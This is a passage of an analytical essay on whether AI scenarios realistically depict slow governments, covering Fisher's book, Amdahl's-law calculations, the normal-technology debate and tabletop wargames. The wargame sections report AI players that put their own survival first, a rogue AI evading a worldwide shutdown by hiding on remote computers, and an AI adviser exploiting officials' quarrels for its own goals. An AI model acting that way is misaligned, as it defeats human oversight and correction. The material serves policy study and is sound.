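In *Liberty by Design* (2025), the programmer Jordan Fisher gives the most detailed picture of a government that speeds up but keeps its old constitution. Fisher starts from the idea that slowness protects people by giving them time to see a policy's early results and organise against it. If AI made society move ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would be like 40 years in power.

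Fisher expects the executive to automate first. It employs far more people than Congress, so it has more labour for AI to multiply, and it has to keep up with foreign governments. In one of the book's two stories, officials hand agency after agency to AI. Services improve and taxes fall, so even the opposition has little to complain about. Congress can't keep up with the executive, and the president becomes a dictator.

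In the other story, Congress and the courts have AI too. A president in 2030 orders the FBI's AI to investigate a former rival as a suspected agent of a foreign enemy, while North Korea's AI plants the evidence. Congress's AI reads every presidential order and flags this one within moments. A few senators review it and approve about $10,000 of computing for an inquiry. Minutes later, the FBI's AI reports a case, and the Justice Department gets a preliminary hearing five minutes after that. An AI defending the accused finds gaps in the records of the companies involved, and the president's scheme fails.

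In Fisher's story, the senators and the judge are still human, but nearly everything around their decisions is faster, such as collecting documents, finding a lawyer and getting a court date. An AI lawyer running at 50 times human speed can do about four hours of preparation in the five minutes the judge has. Five minutes may be enough for the judge to take a first look, and cases that go further get a full trial, with closer scrutiny and a free choice of lawyer. But the senators are apparently always available and agree at once, and the story would be more convincing if two of them had disagreed.

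Computing power matters as much as speed, and as with Hanson's ems, an institution that has too little of it falls behind. By law, Congress gets the same computing budget as the executive. The president next plans to have North Korea attack American computer networks, so that Congress diverts computing to defence and has too little left to examine a corrupt new AI properly. The plan fails only because a million citizens pool their own computing allowances and find the AI's hidden flaw.

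Fisher explains the bad future better than the good one. Companies and officials drift into the dictatorship through a series of tempting steps. The good future depends on five laws, dated from 2026 to 2028, which give Congress its AI, its computing budget and its right to inspect. Fisher doesn't show how a Congress without any of these things passed the laws in time, but is aware of the problem, since a later chapter argues for a political alliance to bring about such changes.

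### Who speeds up first

| Work | What still takes human time | Who may decide | How the change comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The lives of ordinary people, outside the main economy | Em rulers, clans and voters, with advice from markets | Competition, with light regulation as a premise |
| Patel | Customers' choices and shareholders' oversight | AI executives, for human owners | No transition described |
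| *Looking back from 2041* | Lawmaking and most regulation | Human directors, in nearly every country | Slow companies fail during the 2030s |
| Bullock and colleagues | Final approval, visits to welfare claimants, delicate diplomacy | Officials and representatives, perhaps with voters' digital twins | AI does the work better and more cheaply; no dates |
| Fisher, hopeful story | Judgements by senators, judges and the president | The same offices as today | Five laws in three years |

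In most of these works, companies speed up more easily than governments. Patel hardly mentions the state, and in *Looking back from 2041* most regulators lag behind the firms they oversee. This is mainly because slow companies lose to competitors and the public is reluctant to let machines govern. Readers can roughly check both causes by comparing how quickly firms and agencies adopted earlier technologies.

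The division between private and public doesn't fit every case, though. In Hanson's scenario, rulers and firms speed up together because ems do both jobs. The executive branch in Fisher's scenario automates eagerly because it has foreign rivals, much as a company has competitors. Congress has no rival that could take over its work, and voters chose its members to use their own judgement. Competition therefore seems to explain decision speed better than ownership does, and it gives writers a better reason to depict a slow legislature than a slow White House.

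The faster governments also have different procedures. In *AI 2027*, officials get superhuman advisers but Congress keeps its old procedures. Fisher gives Congress an AI that reads orders as the president issues them, and gives every defendant a lawyer at once, so work can start without anyone calling a meeting. The tax department in the field study had a good model but no procedure for using it. Unchanged procedures could therefore explain why a legislature with powerful AI stays slow.

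## Arguments that human institutions set a speed limit

Congress can rewrite the procedures that slow it down. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers a more lasting explanation for slow decisions, arguing that people themselves are hard to speed up, however good their machines are.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 had instead been discovered within ten years of 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months.

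If everything had sped up equally, history would have turned out the same, only sooner, because people would also have thought and argued ten times faster. The problem is asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people don't. The essay illustrates this with a missile crisis that lasts 31 hours and a much shorter waking day. During the crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

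MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up unevenly too. They predict the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A medicines regulator might therefore fall less far behind its industry than an agency that oversees software, though few scenarios draw this distinction.

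In their view, superintelligent advisers would help but would not remove the delay, because decisions depend on more than thinking speed. Institutions learn by trial and error, often over a lifetime, and an intelligence explosion leaves no time for that. New treaties can take years to negotiate. Political terms also last years, so whoever holds office at the start may still hold it at the end, and officials who haven't learned the background beforehand may not catch up.

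However, the historical version of the argument leaves out AI advisers, so Kennedy faces the shortened crisis with the same human staff as in 1962. Photographing missile sites, drafting messages and arguing over options took up much of the real thirteen days, and AI could have done some of that work much faster. How much this would have helped depends on how much of the work he could have handed over.

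### What delegation can save

Computer engineers have a formula for a similar problem, called Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up only part of a program. Suppose an institution can delegate a share *a* of the work in a decision to AI, which does it *s* times faster. The whole decision then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}.$$

Take a decision that needs 100 days of work. The agency hands 80 days of it to AI that works at 50 times human speed, and people do the other 20:

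$$20 + \frac{80}{50} = 21.6 \text{ days}.$$

The decision is about 4.6 times faster. It could never be more than 5 times faster, because the 20 human days would remain even if the AI were infinitely fast. For an AI thinking at 50 times human speed, the 21.6 days amount to 1,080 subjective days, or about three years.

| Share delegated | Days to decide | Speed-up | Subjective time for an AI at 50 times human speed |
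|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 13.7 years |
| 50% | 51 | 2.0 times | 7 years |
| 80% | 21.6 | 4.6 times | 3 years |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 times | 11 months |
| 99% | 3.0 | 34 times | 5 months |

A faster AI saves little time when people account for most of the delay. If AI does 80 per cent of the work in a 100-day decision process, people still need 20 days for the rest. Raising the AI from 50 to 500 times human speed shortens the total only from 21.6 days to 20.2, while cutting the human part from 20 days to 5 saves 15 days. A scenario can therefore give a government superb AI and still reasonably show it taking weeks to decide, provided that the human share is large and there is a reason for it.

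*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post, uses Amdahl's law to question how fast research could go in *AI 2027*. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the author admits misunderstanding parts of the scenario's model, especially its definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but still finds the highest speed-ups hard to accept.

The law may apply better to legislatures than to laboratories. An AI that is only as good as a person at a research task can still do it 50 times faster, so the task needn't delay the rest of the research unless it involves waiting for something like an experiment. A parliamentary vote happens at human speed even if an AI would be better at it, because members are legally required to cast the votes themselves.

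The example assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the human part stays at 20 days, though it could easily grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that officials may struggle to choose between conflicting advice from different AIs. If comparing that advice pushed the human part to 30 days, the speed-up would fall from 4.6 times to 3.2. AI could also prepare a hundred proposals at once, and if one minister had to approve them all, most would wait in a queue. But a clear two-page brief might save the minister a week of reading.

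### Physical, legal and temporary steps

Physical processes may take up some of the 20 days. Inspectors have to travel, builders have to install equipment, and a drug's side effects take time to appear. AI can sometimes replace a physical test with a simulation, but otherwise changes in the law or in public confidence won't shorten these processes.

The speed of human thought, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat as a physical limit, slows a decision only when a person has to make or check it. Nobody can make a senator think 50 times faster, but a country could let an AI make some of the decisions senators make now. The argument from slow human thought is therefore incomplete without a defense of the claim that people will or should keep making these decisions.

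Comment periods, notice periods and terms of office are set by law, and governments can change some much more easily than others. American agencies can already skip public comment on a rule when they have good cause, whereas changing a president's term would take a constitutional amendment. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of British and American officials working on sensitive matters, who in early 2025 could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Their departments could revise or waive the requirements that made this difficult, and could sign confidentiality agreements with the AI companies before the next models came out.

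Waiving a step has drawbacks. The public uses a comment period to object, so an agency that skips it may save two months but make a worse rule. Somebody also has to decide on the waiver, and that decision usually takes as long as it did before. If a legislature needs a year to pass an emergency procedure, the procedure will come too late for an emergency that lasts six months, so a scenario author who wants quick waivers in 2027 should probably have the legislature authorise them earlier.

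Other steps exist only because people don't trust AI. OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027* read and debate the AIs' reports for this reason. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement by the scenario's authors and some of their main critics, says that today's AI should not control government decisions, nuclear weapons or technology companies. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions once somebody has rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control, which they think nobody is close to doing. The reason for such human checks is therefore temporary, and a scenario that keeps them after people have come to trust AI needs a different one.

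Trust in AI advice can also grow slowly. A forecasting AI might earn trust within months by predicting next week's prices, but it takes decades to learn whether advice on a constitution or a pension system was good. Even if AI advice proves reliable, officials may not follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

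Suppose the 20 human days consist of a 10-day notice period, 5 days of checking the AI's work and 5 days in which ministers argue. Waiving the notice period brings the total down from 21.6 days to 11.6. If people then trust AI enough to let it do the checking at 50 times human speed, the total falls to

$$5 + \frac{80 + 5}{50} = 6.7 \text{ days}.$$

The ministers' argument takes up most of the remaining time, and it doesn't fit entirely into any of these kinds of step. People who want different things may keep disagreeing no matter how fast they can read. They may also stall on purpose, because a side that can wait often gets better terms.

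MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a way to shorten some negotiations. Two governments could each send an AI delegate that knows its own side's secrets, let the delegates work out a deal, and have them forget everything except the terms. This could save the months that negotiators spend guessing what the other side would accept. But a parliament could still refuse to ratify the deal.

### A test with slow companies

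*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, describes three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power. Comparing them makes it easier to judge whether an author's beliefs about faster AI fit with their beliefs about slower people.

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company of the near future, with about 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than the median researcher at such a company, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people.

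Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieved in at most a tenth of its year. If losing that much labour slows progress tenfold, he argues, gaining at least as much should speed it up about tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster, has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and who would be wrong to make the same argument about their own companies.

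He also lists reasons why the two steps might differ. Large workforces are harder to coordinate. He tries to allow for this by making the upward jump in staff ten times larger than the downward one. A week is barely enough to get started on a project. A farmer with a good balance of land and water would lose most of the harvest without the water but gain little from a hundred times more.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss only AI research. The extension to governments that follows isn't theirs.

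If Congress kept its usual members, powers and calendar, but its lawyers, researchers and other staff worked only one week a year, most people would presumably expect it to write fewer and worse laws and to spot problems later. People who expect this should also expect staff who work 50 times faster to make some difference. An author who gives Congress a superhuman staff but exactly the same tempo needs to explain why extra staff time wouldn't help when losing it would hurt.

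The farmer's problem may explain this, since extra staff work adds little when members' attention is limited, just as extra water adds little when land is limited. Greenblatt doubts that the problem matters much for AI research, because the field's computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and researchers kept finding uses for it. Legislatures have no comparable history. The House of Representatives has had 435 members for most of the past century, so it could well have reached the point where more staff work adds little. Disagreement may also break the symmetry, since faster staff would give both sides better arguments and more amendments.

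Some views pass the test. Someone who thinks a few party leaders settle everything important might expect Congress to manage almost as well with its staff away for 51 weeks, and can consistently depict a Congress that gains little from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's view also passes, because their thought experiment takes waking hours away from decision-makers, whereas AI advisers add thinking time only for the people who help them.

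### Institutions as a brake on AI itself

In these arguments, AI advances faster than institutions can respond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions also slow AI's effects on the world, which would leave governments much more time. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They call it "normal" because they think it will spread as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, with large and often surprising effects.

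*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. A company first has to turn a model into a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations may need new structures or new laws before they benefit much. Each stage has its own speed limit. Many of these limits lie outside the AI, so a laboratory can't remove them by designing a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some of the limits should exist, so their view is partly a recommendation.

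If these arguments are right, the 50-fold multipliers in *AI 2027* overstate how far AI would outpace most regulators. If a hospital takes three years to adopt a diagnostic system, the health ministry has three years to write rules for it, however many subjective years pass for the AIs in the laboratory.

Their evidence comes mainly from sensitive uses of AI. In earlier work, they collected about 50 applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because institutions find complex models hard to test. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

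Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference sum up the view as "Adoption happens at human speed". They cite an American survey in which 40 per cent of adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours on it. The survey dates from August 2024, so it shows how quickly adoption began but is weak evidence of current use.

Some economists expect bottlenecks to limit growth similarly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by the economist Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. Output rises by only 19 per cent over a few decades because the other half still limits production. A government could easily keep up with growth at that pace, though it might still struggle with a cyberattack.

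Competition can cancel out some of the time AI saves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in legal services, each side uses its higher productivity to fight harder. A court might therefore get longer filings from both parties and reach its judgment no sooner. This explains a slow court better than a general claim that the law is slow, because readers can check whether filings have grown.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't write dated scenarios, but when the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years up to 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. One story is a small sample, but it suggests that readers should trust a scenario's predictions about institutions less than its predictions about AI, even when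 the author has a good record.

### Who sets the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious ones. For example, hospitals may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

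The reply names three groups whose use of AI matters most: AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff), and the military. The companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the barriers that delay hospitals hardly apply to them. Once they have superintelligence, they could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

The group is probably right about companies. If one laboratory automates its research and pulls ahead, its slower rivals don't hold it back. But a legislature needs a majority, so its pace depends on the members whose votes decide the result. A treaty that needs everyone's consent can move only as fast as the most reluctant country. The same spread of AI among individuals could therefore speed up a company a lot, a legislature somewhat and a treaty hardly at all.

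The reply also describes politicians and their staff as some of the most important users of AI and predicts that AI will help cut red tape, which makes the slow Congress in *AI 2027* harder to defend.

By the time of their joint statement, the two sides had found that they agreed more than they expected. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology and spread fairly gradually before strong AGI arrives. They also think that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result won't be normal at all.

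Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI by itself, because the AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it learned. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it thinks AI can learn from much less experience than it needs today. It observes that driving software took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

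Both groups also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Slow adoption gives a government only limited help here, because hospitals, courts and factories can delay the use of a new AI but not the work inside the laboratory that builds it. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has to decide about an AI that is still inside the company, so slow adoption elsewhere gives its members no extra time.

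*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A government that had adapted comfortably for five years could still be unprepared if the impacts sped up in the sixth.

### Why governments adopt AI late

Vaintrob (2025), in the Forethought article *The AI Adoption Gap*, explains why the US government was using AI less than private companies were. Agencies have few technical staff, awkward purchasing rules and old computer systems. Much of their data is sensitive, and some of it isn't digital. Officials who try something new risk blame if it fails and gain little if it works. Legal requirements add more delay.

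A scenario writer could use any of these as a cause, and readers could check it. A government can also remove these causes, at least in part, by raising salaries, simplifying procurement or replacing old systems, none of which requires officials to think faster.

Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next model, and those that don't may go out of business. Newer kinds of AI, such as autonomous agents, may also be harder for governments to adopt than chatbots.

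If AI progress accelerates, a government that gets AI after a constant delay can fall further behind. In *AI 2027*, AI multiplies the leading company's research speed by 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, and about 50 in September. An agency that always gets this AI three months late would have the March version in June, when the company's multiplier is 2.5 times as high. In September it would have the June version, and the company's multiplier would be about 5 times as high.

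The gap might stay small if adoption became a national priority, AI progress stalled, or the government took more direct control of AI development. In *AI 2027*, the White House comes close to such control through its seats on the Oversight Committee, while Congress has no similar role. Vaintrob warns that power could shift between branches in this way without anyone planning it, because offices with AI can handle more work and so take on more responsibility.

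The article also describes AI tools that could collect what different groups want from a bill, suggest compromises and check whether the text conflicts with existing law. In terms of Amdahl's law, these tools would increase the share of legislative work that Congress can delegate to AI. Members would still have to accept a compromise, but they might find one before the session ended.

Officials who avoid AI for years may adopt it in a rush after a crisis, with less testing and fewer people who understand it. By then, a handful of companies may control the best systems, leaving the government with less bargaining power. Vaintrob's account suggests that a government could be very slow until a particular month and then reckless, although scenario writers often have to choose between a slow government and a fast one.

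### How long the transition lasts

A simple inequality makes the difference between short and long scenarios more exact. Suppose an institution needs a time $A$ to put AI to serious use, and the transition to superintelligence takes a time $D$. If

$$D < A,$$

the transition is over before the institution has adapted, and a scenario can reasonably show it working much as it does today. If $D$ is several times longer than $A$, the author has to explain what kept it the same.

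Nobody has a good general estimate of $A$. If an agency needed a year to get the money, a year to buy and secure the system, and a year to train staff and rewrite procedures, $A$ would be three years. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of American strategies, the time from automated coding to AI that could take over is about one year if companies race and about six if the United States and China agree to slow down. The agency would not have enough time to adapt in the race, but under the agreement it would finish with about three years left.

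David J. Higgs, a LessWrong commenter, makes a similar point in defence of *AI 2027*. The scenario's most important events happen mostly within 2027, and society would have more time to change alongside the AI if they were spread over 2029 to 2034. Higgs thinks the scenario is more likely to be wrong about the speed of the intelligence explosion than about how little society changes during it.

This gives a reason, not stated in *AI 2027*, for the scenario's slow Congress. In the slowdown ending, the public has had superhuman AI for only four months when the Vice President calls Congress too slow. Few legislatures would rewrite their procedures in that time. But their staff could start using the AI on the first day, as the doctors did with ChatGPT, so bills and briefings should already be coming faster even if votes aren't.

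The argument also depends on when governments start adapting to AI. They have had access to useful chatbots since late 2022, almost five years before the committee in *AI 2027* votes. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research is among the harder jobs to automate, so by the time AI can do much of it, AI will already be able to do many other jobs and will have spread widely through the economy. Governments would then have years of practice with AI before the intelligence explosion began. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress in 2026 suggests that AI may accelerate research inside the laboratories before it spreads through the rest of the economy, which would support Higgs's argument.

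Experience with older AI may not fully carry over to newer AI. An agency that has learned to draft letters with a chatbot still has to decide what a thousand autonomous agents may do without permission. If each new kind of AI takes two years to absorb and a better one arrives every year, the agency could spend a decade adopting AI and never catch up. That would justify depicting an agency as slow even late in a long scenario, as long as the scenario shows it trying to keep up.

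Unless the conditions they must adapt to keep changing, lack of time does little to explain why institutions would stay the same for ten years. One purpose of *AI 2040*'s slowdown, Axios reported, is to give governments time to work out policy. If the slowdown succeeded in this, there would have to be a better reason for institutions to still work as they do in 2026.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest lengthening the transition by starting it earlier. If researchers found some of the possible improvements in algorithms now, fewer would remain for AI to find all at once, and the fastest part of the intelligence explosion might be less extreme. Governments would also have good AI advice for longer before they faced the hardest decisions. The risk is that governments would have less time to prepare before the transition began.

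A long scenario can still justify depicting institutions as slow. Constitutions may fix the dates of elections, voters may insist that people make the final decisions, and countries may go on disagreeing about who should benefit. These reasons explain why particular steps stay slow, but not why a president in 2031 would wait weeks for a briefing that AI could prepare in minutes, or why several crises in a row would fail to set off the kind of rushed adoption that Vaintrob fears.

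## What tabletop exercises show about governments under time pressure

In a tabletop exercise, people rehearse the kind of crisis that might make a government rush. Each person or team takes a role, such as the US government, the Chinese government or a leading AI company. A facilitator describes the situation, the players discuss it and announce their moves, and the facilitator decides what the moves achieved. Then the story jumps forward and the next turn begins.

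The AI researcher Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a game based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people played roles that included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everybody working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

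### What the players did

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page counts more than 30 runs of this game, which takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. However, cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war. The same starting position has therefore led to both very passive and very aggressive governments, though the project doesn't publish how often each happens.

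These runs aren't an independent check on *AI 2027*, because the scenario drew on earlier exercises and the game now uses the scenario's forecast. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so players can't act in 2026. The AI Futures Project chose that starting date partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely any earlier.

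*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a player's account of another game based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington. The AI went rogue so openly that everyone had a clear warning. The players agreed to shut AI down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but this took "a few months", and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. They had also switched off every AI that might have helped them fight it. At the end, the players largely agreed that the rogue AI would probably outmanoeuvre them.

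*Intelligence Rising* is an older game about a race between states and AI companies, usually with four teams. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that companies in the game tend to stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, a concern that the game's developers say has grown over time. The game is a useful warning about what frightened governments may consider, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real cabinet would deliberate before ordering a strike.

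RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more uniform. Rich Girven, who works on them at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages 13 or 14 players. The total number of runs is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger sets, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts took part in ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

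*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, describing four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

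All four groups wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response, because the best responses conflicted. If China had attacked, the players wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

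Every group proposed shutting down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get the cooperation of their manufacturers, some of which were foreign. The players wanted a shutdown plan prepared in advance and a back channel to China already in place, since diplomacy would be hard to organise in the time available. By the second turn, they were discussing counterattacks as drastic as using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

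A committee can order a shutdown in an afternoon, but if nobody has a list of the machines, the order won't do much.

The four groups, however, differed considerably in government experience. By my count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff. All eleven players in one game came from government, while nine of the twelve in another were junior analysts. A junior analyst's choices when playing Secretary of State are weaker evidence of what a real one would do than a former deputy secretary's choices, even if the two happen to agree.

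In another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI first and asks for government support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes.

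The game gives some evidence that people playing officials will set procedure aside when they believe a deadline is close. It also suggests that two officials with the same intelligence report may disagree about whether there is an emergency. But the game ends with advice to the president, so nobody finds out whether skipping procedure was lawful or saved any time.

### The rules set the tempo

The speed of a government in these games depends heavily on a choice the designers make before anyone sits down. If a turn covers $T$ months and a team gets $m$ sets of moves per turn, the team can act

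$$\frac{m}{T}$$

times a month. With one set of moves every three months, that is four a year. If the laboratory gets one set too, it has the same decision tempo as the government, even if its AI thinks 50 times faster than anyone in the White House. The AI's speed affects the game only through what the facilitator lets it achieve between turns.

The table shows how much a single turn can leave out. The last column uses a hypothetical law that takes 18 months to pass.

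| Length of a turn | Thinking time for an AI at 50 times human speed | Turns needed to pass the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 1 year | 78 |
| 1 month | About 4 years | 18 |
| 3 months | 12.5 years | 6 |
| 1 year | 50 years | 2, with the second half used |

In a game that runs from April to the end of 2027 in three-month turns, such a law would realistically never take effect. But if a player announces it in the first turn, it may well be in force in the second unless the facilitator objects. The same can happen with a contract that has to go to tender, or a seizure of data centres that the owners would challenge in court. The facilitator can add delays, but has only minutes to judge how long each should be.

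The exercises also compress the players' time. Adler's group had half an hour to play through three months, or about 520 office hours, so each minute of play represented more than 17 hours of work. Nobody had to draft anything or wait for a lawyer. A team playing "the United States" doesn't need to win a vote in Congress unless the facilitator or another player insists on it. RAND's players sit on an executive-branch committee, and no one represents the legislature or the courts. The exercises therefore provide very little evidence about whether a slow Congress is realistic.

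All this makes governments look faster than they are, but limiting each team to a fixed number of moves can also make them look slower. A real administration has thousands of people working on different things at once. Over three months it could tighten export controls, negotiate with two countries and investigate a company, while a team with one set of moves may have to choose among these. Governments in these games probably finish each action too quickly and take too few actions. I see no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

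Turn length may explain the fatal delay in the Washington game. If its rounds also represented a few months each, a shutdown that players ordered in one round and completed by the next would have taken "a few months" no matter how fast they acted. With weekly turns, the same players might have caught the AI before it escaped, or the facilitator might have ruled that unplugging the world's servers takes half a year. The story shows that players were willing to order a shutdown, but not how long one would take.

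RAND's one-week gap has a similar effect. The players in Robot Insurgency cared most about identifying the attacker, and under the script they learn its identity within a week, whatever they decide. Real investigations can take much longer. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack in December 2017, seven months after it happened, although officials may have been privately confident sooner. If the players had spent seven months unsure whether to confront China or ask for its help, the main finding might have been about their inability to decide.

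The games also remove most of the time it takes to recognise a problem, which is six months for the White House in *AI 2027*. People who have agreed to play a game about AGI believe in the problem as soon as the facilitator describes it. Robot Insurgency preserves some of the uncertainty by hiding the attacker's identity, but its players still know they have come to discuss an AI crisis. A game that starts with the briefing therefore measures only how quickly a government decides after it has recognised the problem.

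RAND at least states its assumptions. Smith and colleagues set their crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from what the scenario changes. That is reasonable for institutions over so short a period. Smith and colleagues also think American policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for most of them in advance. The games therefore start from the premise that the government reacts late, so their results can't confirm it.

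Tabletop exercises can show which options people turn to and which they forget. When four groups with different backgrounds all ask for a way to shut down particular machines, a scenario writer has good reason to include that request. The writer still has to find out elsewhere how long the shutdown would take.

### AI on the government's side

None of these accounts describes a government team that got extra moves for having AI, which would be the most direct way to represent a faster government. In Robot Insurgency, a human expert briefs the players, and their imaginary staff have already prepared the options. The players asked for more help from AI. In every run, some argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and some suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the experts.

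In one way, though, the format already resembles a government with excellent AI. Players arrive to a finished briefing and a set of options, so the preparation an AI might do takes no time and only the human part of the decision is left. The players still struggled, mainly because they didn't know who had attacked and disagreed about what to risk. Better staff work would have helped them identify the attacker if it had produced evidence faster, but it would have done less to resolve their disagreement about risk.

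In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, an AI adviser became so persuasive that everyone with strategic influence needed its advice, and it used their quarrels to pursue its own goals. The advice changed who had power, but this doesn't show that it made governments quicker. The organisers decided how capable each government was before play began. In that run, they had made China's government unusually alarmed and competent, and the AI won easily. In a version where they made the American government alarmed and competent instead, humans won easily because they managed to pause AI development. America's greater computing power and influence may explain the difference.

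In *No Man's Land*, an eight-player game from the investment firm Lux Capital, the president has promised to fire all federal workers within four years. This makes the automation of government part of the plot, but the four-year deadline is a campaign promise, not an estimate of how long automation would take.

RAND's plans come closer to a real test. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those games with the original four could show whether faster information changes what players choose. To learn whether it also changes how soon they choose, RAND would have to let their decisions determine when the second turn begins, instead of fixing it at one week.

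## Experiments on how people imagine growth and unfamiliar worlds

Scenario writers decide how often governments can act, as the designers of tabletop exercises do. When a writer gives no reason for a slow Congress, readers may suspect a habit of imagining the future as a version of the present. Psychologists have tested for several forms of this habit since the 1970s by asking participants to continue rows of numbers, estimate the spread of a virus, invent animals and predict their own personalities. None of these tasks involved a legislature, so applying the results to AI scenarios takes some guesswork.

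### Underestimating growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, for example by doubling it every month. People who judge this growth intuitively usually expect something closer to a straight line, an error called exponential growth bias. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria measured this bias in 1975 by asking people to continue number series and graphs.

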